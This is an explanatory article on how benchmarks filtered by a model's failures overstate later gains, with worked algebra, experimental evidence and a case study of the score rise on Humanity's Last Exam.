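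Stretching is much weaker in the running example. The 5-point gain on the pool raises the filtered score by 7 points instead of 16.7, because most of N's extra successes are on items that the builder discarded after F solved them on the filtering run. Luck and disagreement between models spread N's gains over the whole pool, so the filtered benchmark measures only part of them.

### After the first jump

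Now compare two outside models, N1 and a later N2. Subtracting one score from the other gives

score of N2 − score of N1 = (μN2 − μN1) − (Cov(F,N2) − Cov(F,N1)) ÷ (1 − μF)

The filter can distort the gap between the two models only if their covariances with F differ. Otherwise the last term vanishes and the measured gain equals the pool gain. F's bad luck doesn't affect the gap, because F's score is no longer part of the comparison.

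The table extends the example to later outside models, each five points better on the pool than the last, and then to a perfect model. It keeps φ at 0.5 for as long as that value is possible.

| Model | Score on the pool | Score on the kept items | Rise per pool point since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, on the run that selected the items | 70% | 0% | |
| N | 75% | 42% | 8.4 |
| Second outside model | 80% | 49% | 1.5 |
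| Third outside model | 85% | 58% | 1.7 |
| Fourth outside model | 90% | 67% | 1.9 |
| Perfect model | 100% | 100% | 3.3 |

Most of the distortion is in the first jump. Each point gained on the pool appears as more than eight points on the filtered benchmark from F to N, but only one and a half from N to the next model. A chart that started with N would show the pace of progress much more accurately.

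But the curve then steepens again, although progress on the pool is steady. To reach 100% on both sets, N must gain 25 points on the pool and 58 on the kept items, so each remaining pool point must add 2.3 points on the kept items on average. The curve steepens because strong models fail mostly hard items, and F usually failed those too. In the table, the model at 90% fails 100 items in the pool, and 99 of them are in the kept set. Almost every further success therefore adds 1/300 to the kept-set score but only 1/1,000 to the pool score.

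A φ of 0.5 is about the highest value possible for a model at 90%, so the last step is unusually steep. A lower φ would make the bend gentler, and a φ of zero would remove it. The table also assumes that the key gives a correct answer for every item, so a perfect model could reach 100%.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found a very sharp version of this curve. They tested 204 image classifiers on a range of datasets and compared each classifier's score on ImageNet-A with its score on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among stronger ones, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They call this bend a "knee". On datasets without this filtering, scores initially dropped less, but later models closed the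 gap slowly.

Without luck, the curve should have a knee like this. A model weaker than F solves only items that F also solves, so it scores zero on the kept ones. Once a model passes F, each extra point of accuracy on the pool adds 1 ÷ (1 − μF) points to its score on the kept items. If ResNet-50 gets about 90% on ordinary photographs of these objects, the slope should be about ten. The observed slope is close to this, but the agreement may be partly accidental, because the photographs in ImageNet-A came from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, and ordinary ImageNet is only a stand-in for that pool.

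The large distortion happens once per benchmark, but each new filtered benchmark brings a new F at or near zero and a new first jump. Goel worries that if every benchmark works this way, people will learn that large improvements often don't match their own experience with the models, and will stop paying attention to them.

### Relatives of the filter model

A model can have a high covariance with F because its developer built it in a similar way. Suppose two outside models both score 75% on the pool, but φ is 0.6 for one and 0.5 for the other. They then score 35% and 42% on the kept items. The first scores lower because it shares more of F's weaknesses. Filtering selected for items that expose those weaknesses, as well as for items that F missed through bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the outside models.

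Models seem to resemble others in their family modestly more than they resemble models outside it. In Chen's mixed set, φ averaged 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. At a pool score of 70%, that difference would make a relative of F score about five points lower on F's failures than an unrelated model. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38, and the gap would be only about one and a half points.

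Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied why models make similar errors. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give about 13% and 33%. With other factors held constant, sharing a developer raised the rate on the first leaderboard by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6.

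Kim and colleagues measured whether two models make the same mistake on an item, while φ measures whether they fail the same items. The two measures need not correlate, so the evidence is indirect. But it makes it plausible that a successor from F's developer would inherit some of F's handicap, and that its first published gain would therefore look smaller than a rival's.

Using company names to sort models into related and unrelated ones will also sometimes fail. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

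Kim and colleagues also found higher agreement between more accurate models, especially when both were accurate, even after accounting for developer and architecture. This could make φ change from one generation to the next. If the newest models resemble F more than their predecessors did, the filter will understate recent progress. If they resemble it less, because developers have changed their training methods or because F is now old and relatively weak, the filter will overstate it. If φ fell from 0.5 to 0.4, N's score would rise by almost seven points, as much as it does from N's whole pool gain.

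Li reaches a similar conclusion about panels of filter models. A panel member's own vote can never raise its score on the answers that the panel used for filtering. Li's algebra doesn't settle whether that vote raises or lowers the score of a related model that didn't vote. The related model's score falls if it tends to fail and succeed on the same questions as the panel member. In Li's experiments, related models inherited a small part of the panel member's handicap.

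### What the calculation assumes

The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any two sets of results on the same pool, as long as F's results come from the filtering run. Nobody can calculate φ from the released benchmark, because F fails every item in it by construction. An evaluator who can't see the discarded items has to borrow φ from another benchmark, and the choice changes the result. In the running example, N would score 50% with Chen's lowest average and 40% with the highest.

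The three-part split also assumes that the builder kept exactly the items F failed once. If the builder required several failures instead, F's retest score is lower and the items are harder for everyone, though an outsider's score usually falls by less than F's. If human reviewers then remove some items, the kept set also depends on their choices.

The formula still works for a panel of models if F stands for the panel's decision, with 1 for an item it drops and 0 for one it keeps. But agreement between pairs of models isn't enough to calculate the covariance with that decision. Chen proves that groups of models can have the same scores and the same pairwise correlations and still differ in how often they all fail together.

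Models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. All 67 of Chen's models failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Because 17 problems is a small number, the ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Still, if a benchmark builder keeps only the problems that every model in a large panel fails, the next model will probably score lower than an estimate based on pairwise agreement.

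Guessing, by contrast, lowers the agreement between models. Wang found that when models score close to chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, their results look nearly independent. Two weak models may both be guessing on most items, so the second will get some of the items the first missed right by luck. Using a value of φ estimated from strong models would then underestimate the outsider's score.

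When people write items until a model fails, as they did for Adversarial NLI, there is no fixed pool of items. Every attempted statement could be counted as an item, but the writers were looking for one model's weaknesses, so a value of φ from ordinary test items would probably overstate how many of those weaknesses an outsider shares and therefore understate the outsider's score.

Once a benchmark is public, developers can also change the relationship. Goel expects progress on a filtered benchmark to come mostly from models improving at whatever distinguishes the kept items from the discarded ones. Suppose a developer trains the outsider that matches F on material resembling the kept items, and all 50 items it newly solves are among the 300. It then scores 52% instead of 42%, though its gain on the pool is still five points. The improvement is real, but it covers a narrower set of problems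 than the pool does.

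## What happens in experiments when the filter is changed or removed?

The formulas above require every model's results on the discarded items, which benchmark builders rarely publish. A few researchers have instead filtered a test set themselves and kept the discarded items, so they can switch to a different filter model or remove the filter and see how the scores change.

### Eighteen filter models

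In 2021, Phang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with 18 language models, none with more than about 1.5 billion parameters, and four existing test sets. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The researchers filtered each test set 18 times, once with each model, and then ran all 18 models on every version.

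Phang and colleagues filtered with a variant of AFLite, the algorithm used to filter WinoGrande. Simple classifiers used embeddings from each filter model and learned only from separate training items. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test set. They then scored separate copies of the models, which they had trained on the full training data.

Stronger filter models produced harder tests. On the full MNLI test set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest of the 18 models, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives 33%. On the common-sense sets, by contrast, most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that these sets were harder to begin with, so they contained fewer easy items for the simple classifiers to remove.

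Filtering narrowed the spread of model scores on MNLI, although it is meant to widen it. The 18 models scored between 60.2% and 90.8% on the full set. With the strongest filter, their scores fell within a range of about ten points just above chance. Human annotators also disagreed more often about the items that remained, so some of the lost accuracy may not reflect difficulty.

Contrary to the trend, the weakest models scored slightly better on three of the four sets when the filter model was stronger. This may be because weak models rely on crude rules of thumb. A weak filter model would then keep the items where those rules fail, while a strong one would solve many of those items and so remove them.

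Phang and colleagues also tested whether a filtered dataset is especially difficult for the model used to filter it. They compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the version filtered using the same pretrained model. Nearly every model fell several places, apart from the weakest, which could not fall further, and none rose. Luck in a single training run can't explain much of this, because the scored copies were trained separately from the copies used for filtering, and each result was averaged over several runs. The scored and filtering copies shared weaknesses because they started from the same pretrained model.

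Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, which people had written to fool RoBERTa. They trained their models only on ordinary inference data. Most scored at about chance on these rounds, and the largest DeBERTa models did better, but RoBERTa-large scored clearly below chance. A model scores below chance when it reliably picks a wrong answer. The writers had searched for statements that made RoBERTa do this, and many of those statements still misled a copy trained differently.

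Filtering doesn't always lower scores more for models related to the filter model than for other models. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch and tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier copies of ResNet-50 had misclassified. It scored 2.17%, about the same as the unrelated DenseNet-121. But both scores were so close to zero that any extra disadvantage for the new ResNet-50 would have been hard to detect.

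*DRBENCHER* (2026) describes a program that generates questions requiring both research and arithmetic, with gpt-oss-120b as the filter model. Its developers filtered the same candidates again with Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, and 78.8% of the questions the original filter had kept also passed the new one. They conclude that the choice of filter model mainly determines how hard the questions are. If that were its only effect, though, the weaker model would have failed every question the stronger one failed, and all of those questions would have passed. The other 21.2% must be due to luck or to the two models having different strengths.

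### One vote among many

When a panel of models does the filtering, a single model's result often doesn't affect whether a task stays. Li works out when it does. Suppose a panel of eight keeps a task if fewer than four members solve it. If two or fewer of the other seven solve it, the panel keeps the task whatever member m does, and if four or more do, the panel drops it. Member m decides the outcome only when exactly three of the others solve the task. The panel then keeps the task if m fails it and drops the task if m solves it.

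If an outside model, u, votes in place of m, the kept set changes only on these borderline tasks where m and u disagree. The swap removes tasks that m failed and u solved, and adds tasks that m solved and u failed. Neither change can lower m's score, so m can never score higher on the set chosen with its own vote than on the set chosen with u's vote.

The size of the penalty follows from counting the tasks that change. Let s be m's score on the set chosen with u's vote, and n the number of tasks the panel keeps when m votes. Let e be the number of tasks it keeps only when m votes, and l the number it keeps only when u votes. Then

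penalty = (e × s + l × (1 − s)) ÷ n

Suppose m solves 40 of the 100 tasks kept with u's vote. Putting m back on the panel adds five tasks that m failed and removes three that it solved. Its score falls to 37 of 102, or 36.3%, a penalty of 3.7 points. No term in the formula can be negative, so the penalty can't be negative for any panel or threshold. This is guaranteed only when m's score comes from the same answers that the panel used for filtering. If m is run again, the penalty could in principle be negative.

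To measure the penalty, Li used stored results for more than 120 models on BigCodeBench and 75 on MMLU. Li drew random panels of different sizes, applied the filtering rules from BigCodeBench-Hard and MMLU-Pro, and swapped panel members for outside models. Because adding an outside model changes the filtered set for every model, Li compared each swap with one in which the same outside model replaced a different member.

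On BigCodeBench, a member of an eight-model panel lost 4.07 points, and a member of a 96-model panel lost 0.39. On MMLU, the penalty was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. By symmetry, an outsider exactly as good as a panel member should outscore that member by roughly the same amount on the filtered set. A lead of four to six points over a member of a small panel could therefore appear without any difference in ability.

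These penalties are far smaller than the 35 points that appeared without any progress in the running example. In that example F was the only filter model, so its result alone determined whether each task stayed. The filter removed every task F solved, so F scored zero, but it would have scored 35% if an equally strong model had been the filter instead. In a panel of eight, the results of the other seven models determine whether most tasks stay, so F keeps many of its successes.

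On BigCodeBench, doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty. The penalty multiplied by the number of models stayed between 32 and 38 points for panels of four to 96 models. If this pattern held for a single model, the penalty would be 32 to 38 points. This range includes the example's 35 points, but that is partly a coincidence, because the example's scores are invented and Li tested no panel smaller than four. Still, the match suggests that panels and single filter models produce the same effect at different strengths.

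On MMLU, the penalty shrank more slowly as panels grew. It shrank even more slowly when Li removed a panel member together with its relatives, because larger random panels contained more models from the same family. A large panel made up mostly of one company's models may therefore offer less protection than its size suggests.

### How much of the penalty lasts?

BigCodeBench gives each task in two forms, one with a detailed technical description and one with a shorter instruction in ordinary language. Li filtered the tasks using models' results on the detailed form, then scored the same models on the short form. In panels of eight models, members lost 1.24 points on the short form, compared with 4.05 on the results used for filtering. Across panels of four to 64 models, and whichever form was used for filtering, between 31% and 34% of the loss also appeared on the other form.

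About two-thirds of the penalty came from the particular answers the model gave in the filtering run, and a third reflected something more lasting about the model. Rerunning the model with the same prompt would probably preserve more than a third of the penalty, since a new prompt also changes which tasks a model finds hard. Rerunning a panel member before comparing it with newer models should therefore remove only part of its penalty.

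Models that only resemble panel members lose much less. Li compared eight-model panels that included four models from one family with panels that included one, again filtering on one prompt form and scoring on the other. Models from that family that were not on the panel scored 0.66 points lower when the panel included four of the family's models, relative to similar models from other families. Li detected the effect in six of seven families, and it was always below one point. Phang and colleagues' models showed a clearer loss, but the filter in their experiment was a single model, another copy of the one being tested.

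Random panels only simulate what benchmark builders do, so Li also examined MMLU-Pro itself. Five of its eight filter models have stored results on the original MMLU from runs not used for filtering. Li compared these five with models of similar overall accuracy that were not part of the filter. On the 6,580 original questions that MMLU-Pro retained, the five filter models scored 1.68 points lower than expected from their accuracy on all the original questions. None of the 53,130 possible groups of five comparison models fell as far short.

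This is about what the simulations would predict. If a third of the 6.48-point penalty for an eight-model panel carried over to a fresh run, the filter models would lose about two points. But individual models varied widely around the average, from a loss of 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b to a gain of about one point for Yi-6B. People also reviewed the questions after filtering, and Li couldn't separate the effects of their choices from the filter's. On MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have up to ten options, the penalty was a similar 1.57 points, but about one in seven groups of comparable models not used in the filter did at least as badly. The effect on the published benchmark is therefore plausible but not well established.

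### When the ranking changes

In Phang and colleagues' experiment, filtering did not keep the models in the right order. Their order depended on which model had done the filtering, even when that model's own copy was left out of the ranking. The strongest filters changed the rankings greatly on MNLI and SNLI. On the two common-sense datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

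Phang and colleagues offer two explanations. Filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or the strongest filters may leave so few solvable items that most models score close to chance. At that level, a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking.

Li's results favour the second explanation, at least for models unrelated to the filter. In 261 of the 2,775 pairs among 75 systems, the system that led on the full set of MMLU questions fell behind on the questions that MMLU-Pro retained. With random subsets of the same size, this happened in only 16 to 39 pairs. But many of the weaker systems were practically guessing on the retained questions. The 31 outside systems that scored below 40% on the full set scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the retained questions, where guessing gives 25%. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, only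 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets. Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results, which may somewhat exaggerate the contrast.

BigCodeBench-Hard gave a similar result. It ranked 935 of 11,628 pairs of models differently from the full benchmark, while random subsets of the same size ranked 615 to 975 pairs differently. Part of the instability in a filtered ranking therefore comes from having fewer items.

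Models descended from the filter models are an exception. Four of the eight models in MMLU-Pro's filter panel were versions of Llama 2. When Li added 79 descendants of the filter models, 36 reversals were large enough to rule out chance, and in every one the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Li then compared the retained questions with random sets matched on subject, estimated difficulty and which option was correct. Descendants of Llama-2-7b swapped rank order with outside systems in 315 of 770 pairs on the retained questions, compared with 34 to 44 pairs on the matched sets.

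That is hard to reconcile with the handicap of under one point that Li measured for relatives of the filter models on BigCodeBench. But the Llama 2 descendants were fairly weak, and many scored near chance on the retained questions, where a small handicap is enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Many were probably also much more closely related to the filter models than the models in Li's families were, since Li grouped models by name.

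### Taking the filter away

The experiments above compare one filter with another, or measure how a filter affects the scores of the models used to run it. Taori and colleagues gave the same series of image classifiers a filtered test and an unfiltered one, which can show how a filter distorts measured progress. Scores on the filtered test, ImageNet-A, showed the knee described earlier. ImageNetV2 is a new test set that other researchers collected without such a filter. Scores on it had no knee and fell almost perfectly along a single line when plotted against scores on the original ImageNet, on suitably scaled axes.

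Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, made the comparison with a language model before and after training. The task was to predict what a short Lua program would print, without reasoning first. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote its own practice programs and tried each one four times. Schröder added the programs it got wrong at least once to the training set, with the correct output obtained by running them. Over three rounds, the training set grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. Schröder repeated the whole process four times with different random seeds.

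The original exam had 889 programs, chosen because the untrained model had failed each of them four times. The same model solved 12 of them when Schröder later ran it with different numerical settings. After one round of training, the four new models solved 92, 118, 121 and 131. Schröder then wrote a new exam of 2,340 programs, without selecting them by the model's answers. The table gives averages over the four repetitions.

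| Model | Original exam (programs the untrained model had failed) | Fresh exam (no selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| After round one | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| After round two | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| After round three | 24.6% | 16.7% |

The first round looks the most successful on the original exam, but on the fresh exam it added 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The later rounds brought real gains of 5.0 and 2.9 points. Most of the gap between the two exams' results comes from the first round, as in the worked example.

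Schröder also generated the original exam from 25 program templates and the fresh one from 78, so the filter may not explain the whole gap between them. Splitting the fresh exam by whether the untrained model solved each program avoids this problem. The untrained model solved 194 programs and failed 2,146. After one round of training, the average score on the failed programs rose from zero to 3.8%, while the average on the solved ones fell from 100% to 62.9%. The trained models gained about 82 programs and lost about 72. A builder who had filtered the fresh exam with the untrained model would have discarded the 194 solved programs and reported a gain of 3.8 points, nine times the gain on the whole exam.

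After three rounds, the same builder would have reported a gain of 11.9 points, but the pool gain was 8.4. The excess was about 3.5 points both times, so it made up a much smaller share of the reported gain once there was real progress.

Schröder attributes most of the first-round rise on the original exam to selection, which may be right but is hard to confirm. That rise was 11.6 points, three times the rise on the failed programs in the fresh exam. If selection alone explained how an equally good model could score 13% on the original exam, the untrained model would have needed to score about 30% on the pool the 889 programs came from, well above its 8.3% on the fresh exam. The first round of training may instead have helped with those 25 templates and done harm elsewhere. Schröder had also designed the training method after seeing how earlier versions did on the same 889 programs, which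 would tend to raise scores on them.

The fresh exam also gives a direct value for φ, because Schröder knows the results on every item in the pool. The formula from the previous section gives a φ of about 0.58 between the untrained model and the models after one round. This is slightly above the averages Chen found between separately developed models, as expected when one model is a retrained version of the other.

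Random variation between test runs contributed nothing to the 3.8 points. When Schröder gave the untrained model the fresh exam twice, its results were identical, so it would have scored zero on a rerun of the programs it had failed. But a small amount of training changed which programs the model got right, and this looked like progress when the programs it newly failed were not counted. Even models trained on the same data with different seeds disagreed on between 90 and 144 of the 2,340 programs, though their average scores were only 0.2 points apart.

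Part of the filter's effect persisted beyond the run that selected the items in all three experiments: Schröder's, Phang and colleagues' with separately trained copies, and Li's with a changed prompt. The size of that lasting effect is much less certain, because Schröder tested one small model on one narrow task, with four repetitions, and has not released the fresh exam for others to check.

Xu and colleagues used their untrained Qwen3-8B as a control for trained versions of the same model, again counting the AIME problems solved at least once after 128 failures. Two methods that trained the model on its own answers appeared to produce gains on 17% to 36% of these problems. The untrained model solved 17.6% on average and 36.4% in the most extreme comparison, so those results are not evidence of new ability. Training on a stronger model's answers produced gains on 55% to 67%, more than the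 untrained model reached in any comparison. The selection inflated every result, but the control still let the researchers identify the method that worked.

Selecting a model's successes produces the opposite illusion. Rinberg and colleagues reran Claude Haiku on problems it had already solved, and it failed 59% of those from AIME and 83% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. By the same reasoning as for the retest score, a model should fail a share (1 − μ)(1 − ρ) of the items it previously solved. Since 1 − μ can't exceed 1, these figures imply that ρ was at most 0.41 on AIME and 0.17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

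## How much of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam can the filter explain?

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, the leading models scored under 10%. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools. The exam's builders kept questions partly because leading models had failed them, so some of this rise could come from the selection, though probably only a small share. The filter affects the first few points of the rise and comparisons between the models used for filtering and other models, but it can't have produced most of the later rise.

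### How the exam was built

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, collected the exam's questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail region supports. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

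Contributors had to test each question on several models before submitting it. Phan and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for questions with images, and added o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions. All the models had to fail a question that required an exact short answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 24% of the final questions are multiple choice.

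The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the model filter. Expert reviewers then helped contributors improve them. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), shows about 6,000 candidates left after this stage. The organisers and selected reviewers chose a public set and a private set from these. After the release, they removed questions that were faulty or easy to answer with a web search, and replaced some from a backup pool. Scale AI's leaderboard page dates the final public set of 2,500 questions to April 2025.

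The exam combines a panel filter with rewriting questions until a model fails. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer options. Many of the 70,000 attempts were probably revised versions of the same questions, so the pool of questions is only loosely defined.

Human review probably removed some of the questions that the models had failed by chance. The second-round scoring guide placed easy questions that models got wrong in a category below the level for inclusion. But this protection was only partial, because first-round reviewers could accept a question below graduate level if the models had failed it.

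### The launch scores

The table gives the scores Phan and colleagues report on the final set of questions for models available around the launch. "High" means o3-mini ran at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Filter model | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | Outside model | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Filter model | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Filter model | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Outside model | 6.6% |
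| o1 | Filter model | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outside model | 8.5% (text only) |
| o3-mini (high) | Outside model | 13.4% (text only) |

The filter models' scores come from fresh runs on the finished exam, so a gain measured from o1's published 8.0% doesn't include o1's bad luck during screening.

These scores are above zero for reasons besides luck. The filter models could already have solved some of the roughly 600 multiple-choice questions during screening. If one of six models had solved each, the models would have averaged 100 correct answers, or 4% of the exam. The grader also changed from GPT-4o to o3-mini. Reviewers also edited questions after the models had failed them, although they had been warned in their instructions that models often succeed once the mathematics is better formatted.

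Phan and colleagues kept the questions that the filter models solved when run again. Removing them would have pushed the scores back towards zero, and the scores would have risen spuriously again on the next run. But they warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

This advice is sensible because guessing could explain a small rise. The multiple-choice questions have at least five options, so a program that guessed at random on them and got everything else wrong could score up to 4.8%, which is more than GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro scored. If a new model scores 5% where an older one scored 3%, it might only have stopped choosing the particular wrong answers that got the multiple-choice questions through the filter.

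### From 8% to 61%

Published scores are hard to compare. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, people often mix results on the full exam with results on its text-only part, and many leaderboards leave out models that use tools, mainly web search and running code. The panel had neither during screening, so scores without tools are better to compare with those from the launch.

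| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | | 26.6% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |

The deep research figure comes from Fortune (2025), the figures for the two Mythos models from R&D World (2026), and the Fable 5.1 figures from a comparison by the software company Vellum. Between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 48.4%, the highest score as of 12 February 2026 according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, released in November.

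Developers ran most of the 2026 tests themselves, but an outside check gave a similar result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scored Claude Fable 5 at 53%, with the model refusing to answer 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, Fable 5 solved about 58% of the questions it attempted, close to Anthropic's own figure of 57.8%.

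Progress varied across companies. In June 2026, R&D World listed GPT-5.5 at 41.4% without tools and Claude Opus 4.8 at 49.8%. Scores with tools barely changed between April and September, though errors in the answer key probably limit how much higher they can go.

### How much could selection contribute?

In the running example, an outside model no better than the filter model scored 35% through selection alone. The same calculation for the exam would require results on the rejected questions, but the launch table includes some outside models about as strong as the filter models.

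DeepSeek-R1 is the most useful of these because it comes from a different company than o1 and DeepSeek presented it as performing on a par with o1. On the text-only questions, it scored 8.5% and o1 scored 7.8%. The margin of error on each score is about one point, so the 0.7-point gap could be chance. Results for the older models are similar. Grok 2 scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-4o on the text-only questions but lower than the other two older filter models.

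This is far below 35% because the questions that were left were hard for almost every model, whether or not it had been on the panel. A question needing an exact answer passed the filter only if every model on the panel got it wrong, which removed most of the questions that only one model would fail. The expert reviewers then rejected more than half of the remaining questions, including some that they thought were too easy.

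o3-mini scored 13.4% and beat o1 by 5.6 points on the text-only questions. Attributing this whole lead to the filter would give a higher estimate of the filter's effect, but the results by subject make that unlikely. In mathematics, o3-mini scored 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%, and in physics the scores were 15.3% and 6.9%. But the two tied in computer science, and o1 was ahead in chemistry and the humanities. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so o3-mini's lead there accounts for most of its overall lead. If the filter had handicapped o1, the effect should have appeared in most subjects. o3-mini is a small model and may know less about the humanities, which the handicap on o1 could have hidden, but the simpler explanation is that o3-mini is better at mathematics.

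For each model, the next table shows how much of Fable 5.1's rise would be due to selection if that model were the outsider that is no better than o1.

| Starting point | Using DeepSeek-R1 | Using o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, roughly the panel's result during screening | 8.5 of 60.9 points (14%) | 13.4 of 60.9 points (22%) |
| o1's published text-only score, 7.8% | 0.7 of 53.1 points (1%) | 5.6 of 53.1 points (11%) |

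The filter therefore explains an estimated one point of a gain measured from o1's published score, with six points as a cautious upper figure. The effect could be larger than six points, because o3-mini shares a developer with o1 and may share some of its weaknesses, so an unrelated model of the same strength might have scored a little higher. The table also compares text-only scores with Fable 5.1's overall score, but this matters little, because o1's scores on the two versions differ by only 0.2 points.

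Later results also show that outside models don't automatically get a large boost. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no part in the filtering, scored 7.8%, slightly less than o1. Of the 33 entries on Scale AI's leaderboard in August 2025, 20 scored below 8.5%. The panel had only six members, so at least a dozen of these must have been outside models.

### Could the filter have produced the later climb?

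Fable 5.1 scored 47.5 points higher than o3-mini, and neither model was used to filter the questions. The filter can therefore inflate this gap only if Fable 5.1 resembles the 2024 panel less than o3-mini does, which is quite possible.

Suppose the filter explained the entire rise, so that Fable 5.1 was no better than o3-mini on the whole pool. If the public questions are typical of the 13,000 that got past the models, Fable 5.1 would solve about 6,200 more of those than o3-mini. To end up with the same pool score, it would have to fail about 6,200 more of the other 57,000, or about one in nine, even though those questions were easier for the panel.

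Losses like this can happen. After one round of training, Schröder's small model failed more than a third of the programs it had previously solved. But leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU before the exam came out. If they had since started failing an extra one in nine of the easier questions, their scores on ordinary tests would have fallen noticeably. Instead, R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people checked. The filter alone is very unlikely to explain the later climb.

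The filter does make the gain look larger, though. If the two models did equally well on the 57,000 rejected attempts, the 6,200 additional questions that the higher-scoring model gets right would raise its score on the whole pool by only about nine points, less than a fifth of the 47.5-point gain on the exam. So a rise from 13% to 61% doesn't mean that models went from knowing an eighth of expert knowledge to three-fifths of it.

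### What else changed

Part of the rest of the rise came from changes in how people build and test models, rather than from models knowing more. The largest change was probably the introduction of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Even among the filter models, o1, which reasons this way, scored 8.0%, while GPT-4o, which doesn't, scored 2.7%.

The *Nature* paper grouped the answers of six reasoning models by length. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling in length up to about 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), then fell. This suggests that part of the rise in exam scores came from using more computing power on each question. It doesn't prove that longer reasoning caused the improvement, or that too much of it does harm, because models may also write more when a question is harder. Higher scores from more computing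 power are a gain in capability for someone who wants an answer, but may not be for other purposes.

Tools add less than early headlines suggested. In February 2025, Fortune compared deep research's 26.6% with roughly 9% for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and called this a nearly threefold jump. But deep research used a newer model, o3, and could search the web and work for up to half an hour. It was also tested two months before the organisers removed easily searchable questions, although they say that this barely changed the scores of leading models. The filter explains little of the jump, because DeepSeek-R1, which was not used to filter the questions, scored no higher than o1.

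The 2026 results allow a cleaner comparison because they include scores for several models both with and without tools. Tools added 10.8 points for GPT-5.5, 8.1 for Opus 4.8, 5.5 for Mythos 5 and 4.1 for Fable 5.1. About four points of the rise from o1's 8.0% without tools to Fable 5.1's 65.0% with them therefore come from the tools.

Contamination is harder to measure. The questions have been public since the launch, and the *Nature* paper lists later models separately because their developers had access to the questions. A model could have seen the answers in training or found them online during the test. According to a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the company guarded against the second problem by blocking websites known to discuss the exam, having another model search the transcripts for retrieved answers, and marking confirmed cases as wrong. These checks can't detect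 answers that a model learned in training.

Developers can also train models on similar questions without using the exam itself. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that the exam has become a target and that rising scores mean models "have gotten better at the kinds of questions the exam contains". This may be partly right, and if so, the gain on exam questions is still real, but there is reason to doubt that it extends to other work.

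### Data that would settle the split

The most useful data would be the rejected questions. The organisers logged the attempts, so they could draw a random sample of, say, 1,000 that failed the filter, have experts remove the faulty ones, and run o1 and a current model on the rest. Combining these results with the two models' scores on questions that passed would give the pool gain directly. The results would also show whether newer models fail some questions that the 2024 panel could answer.

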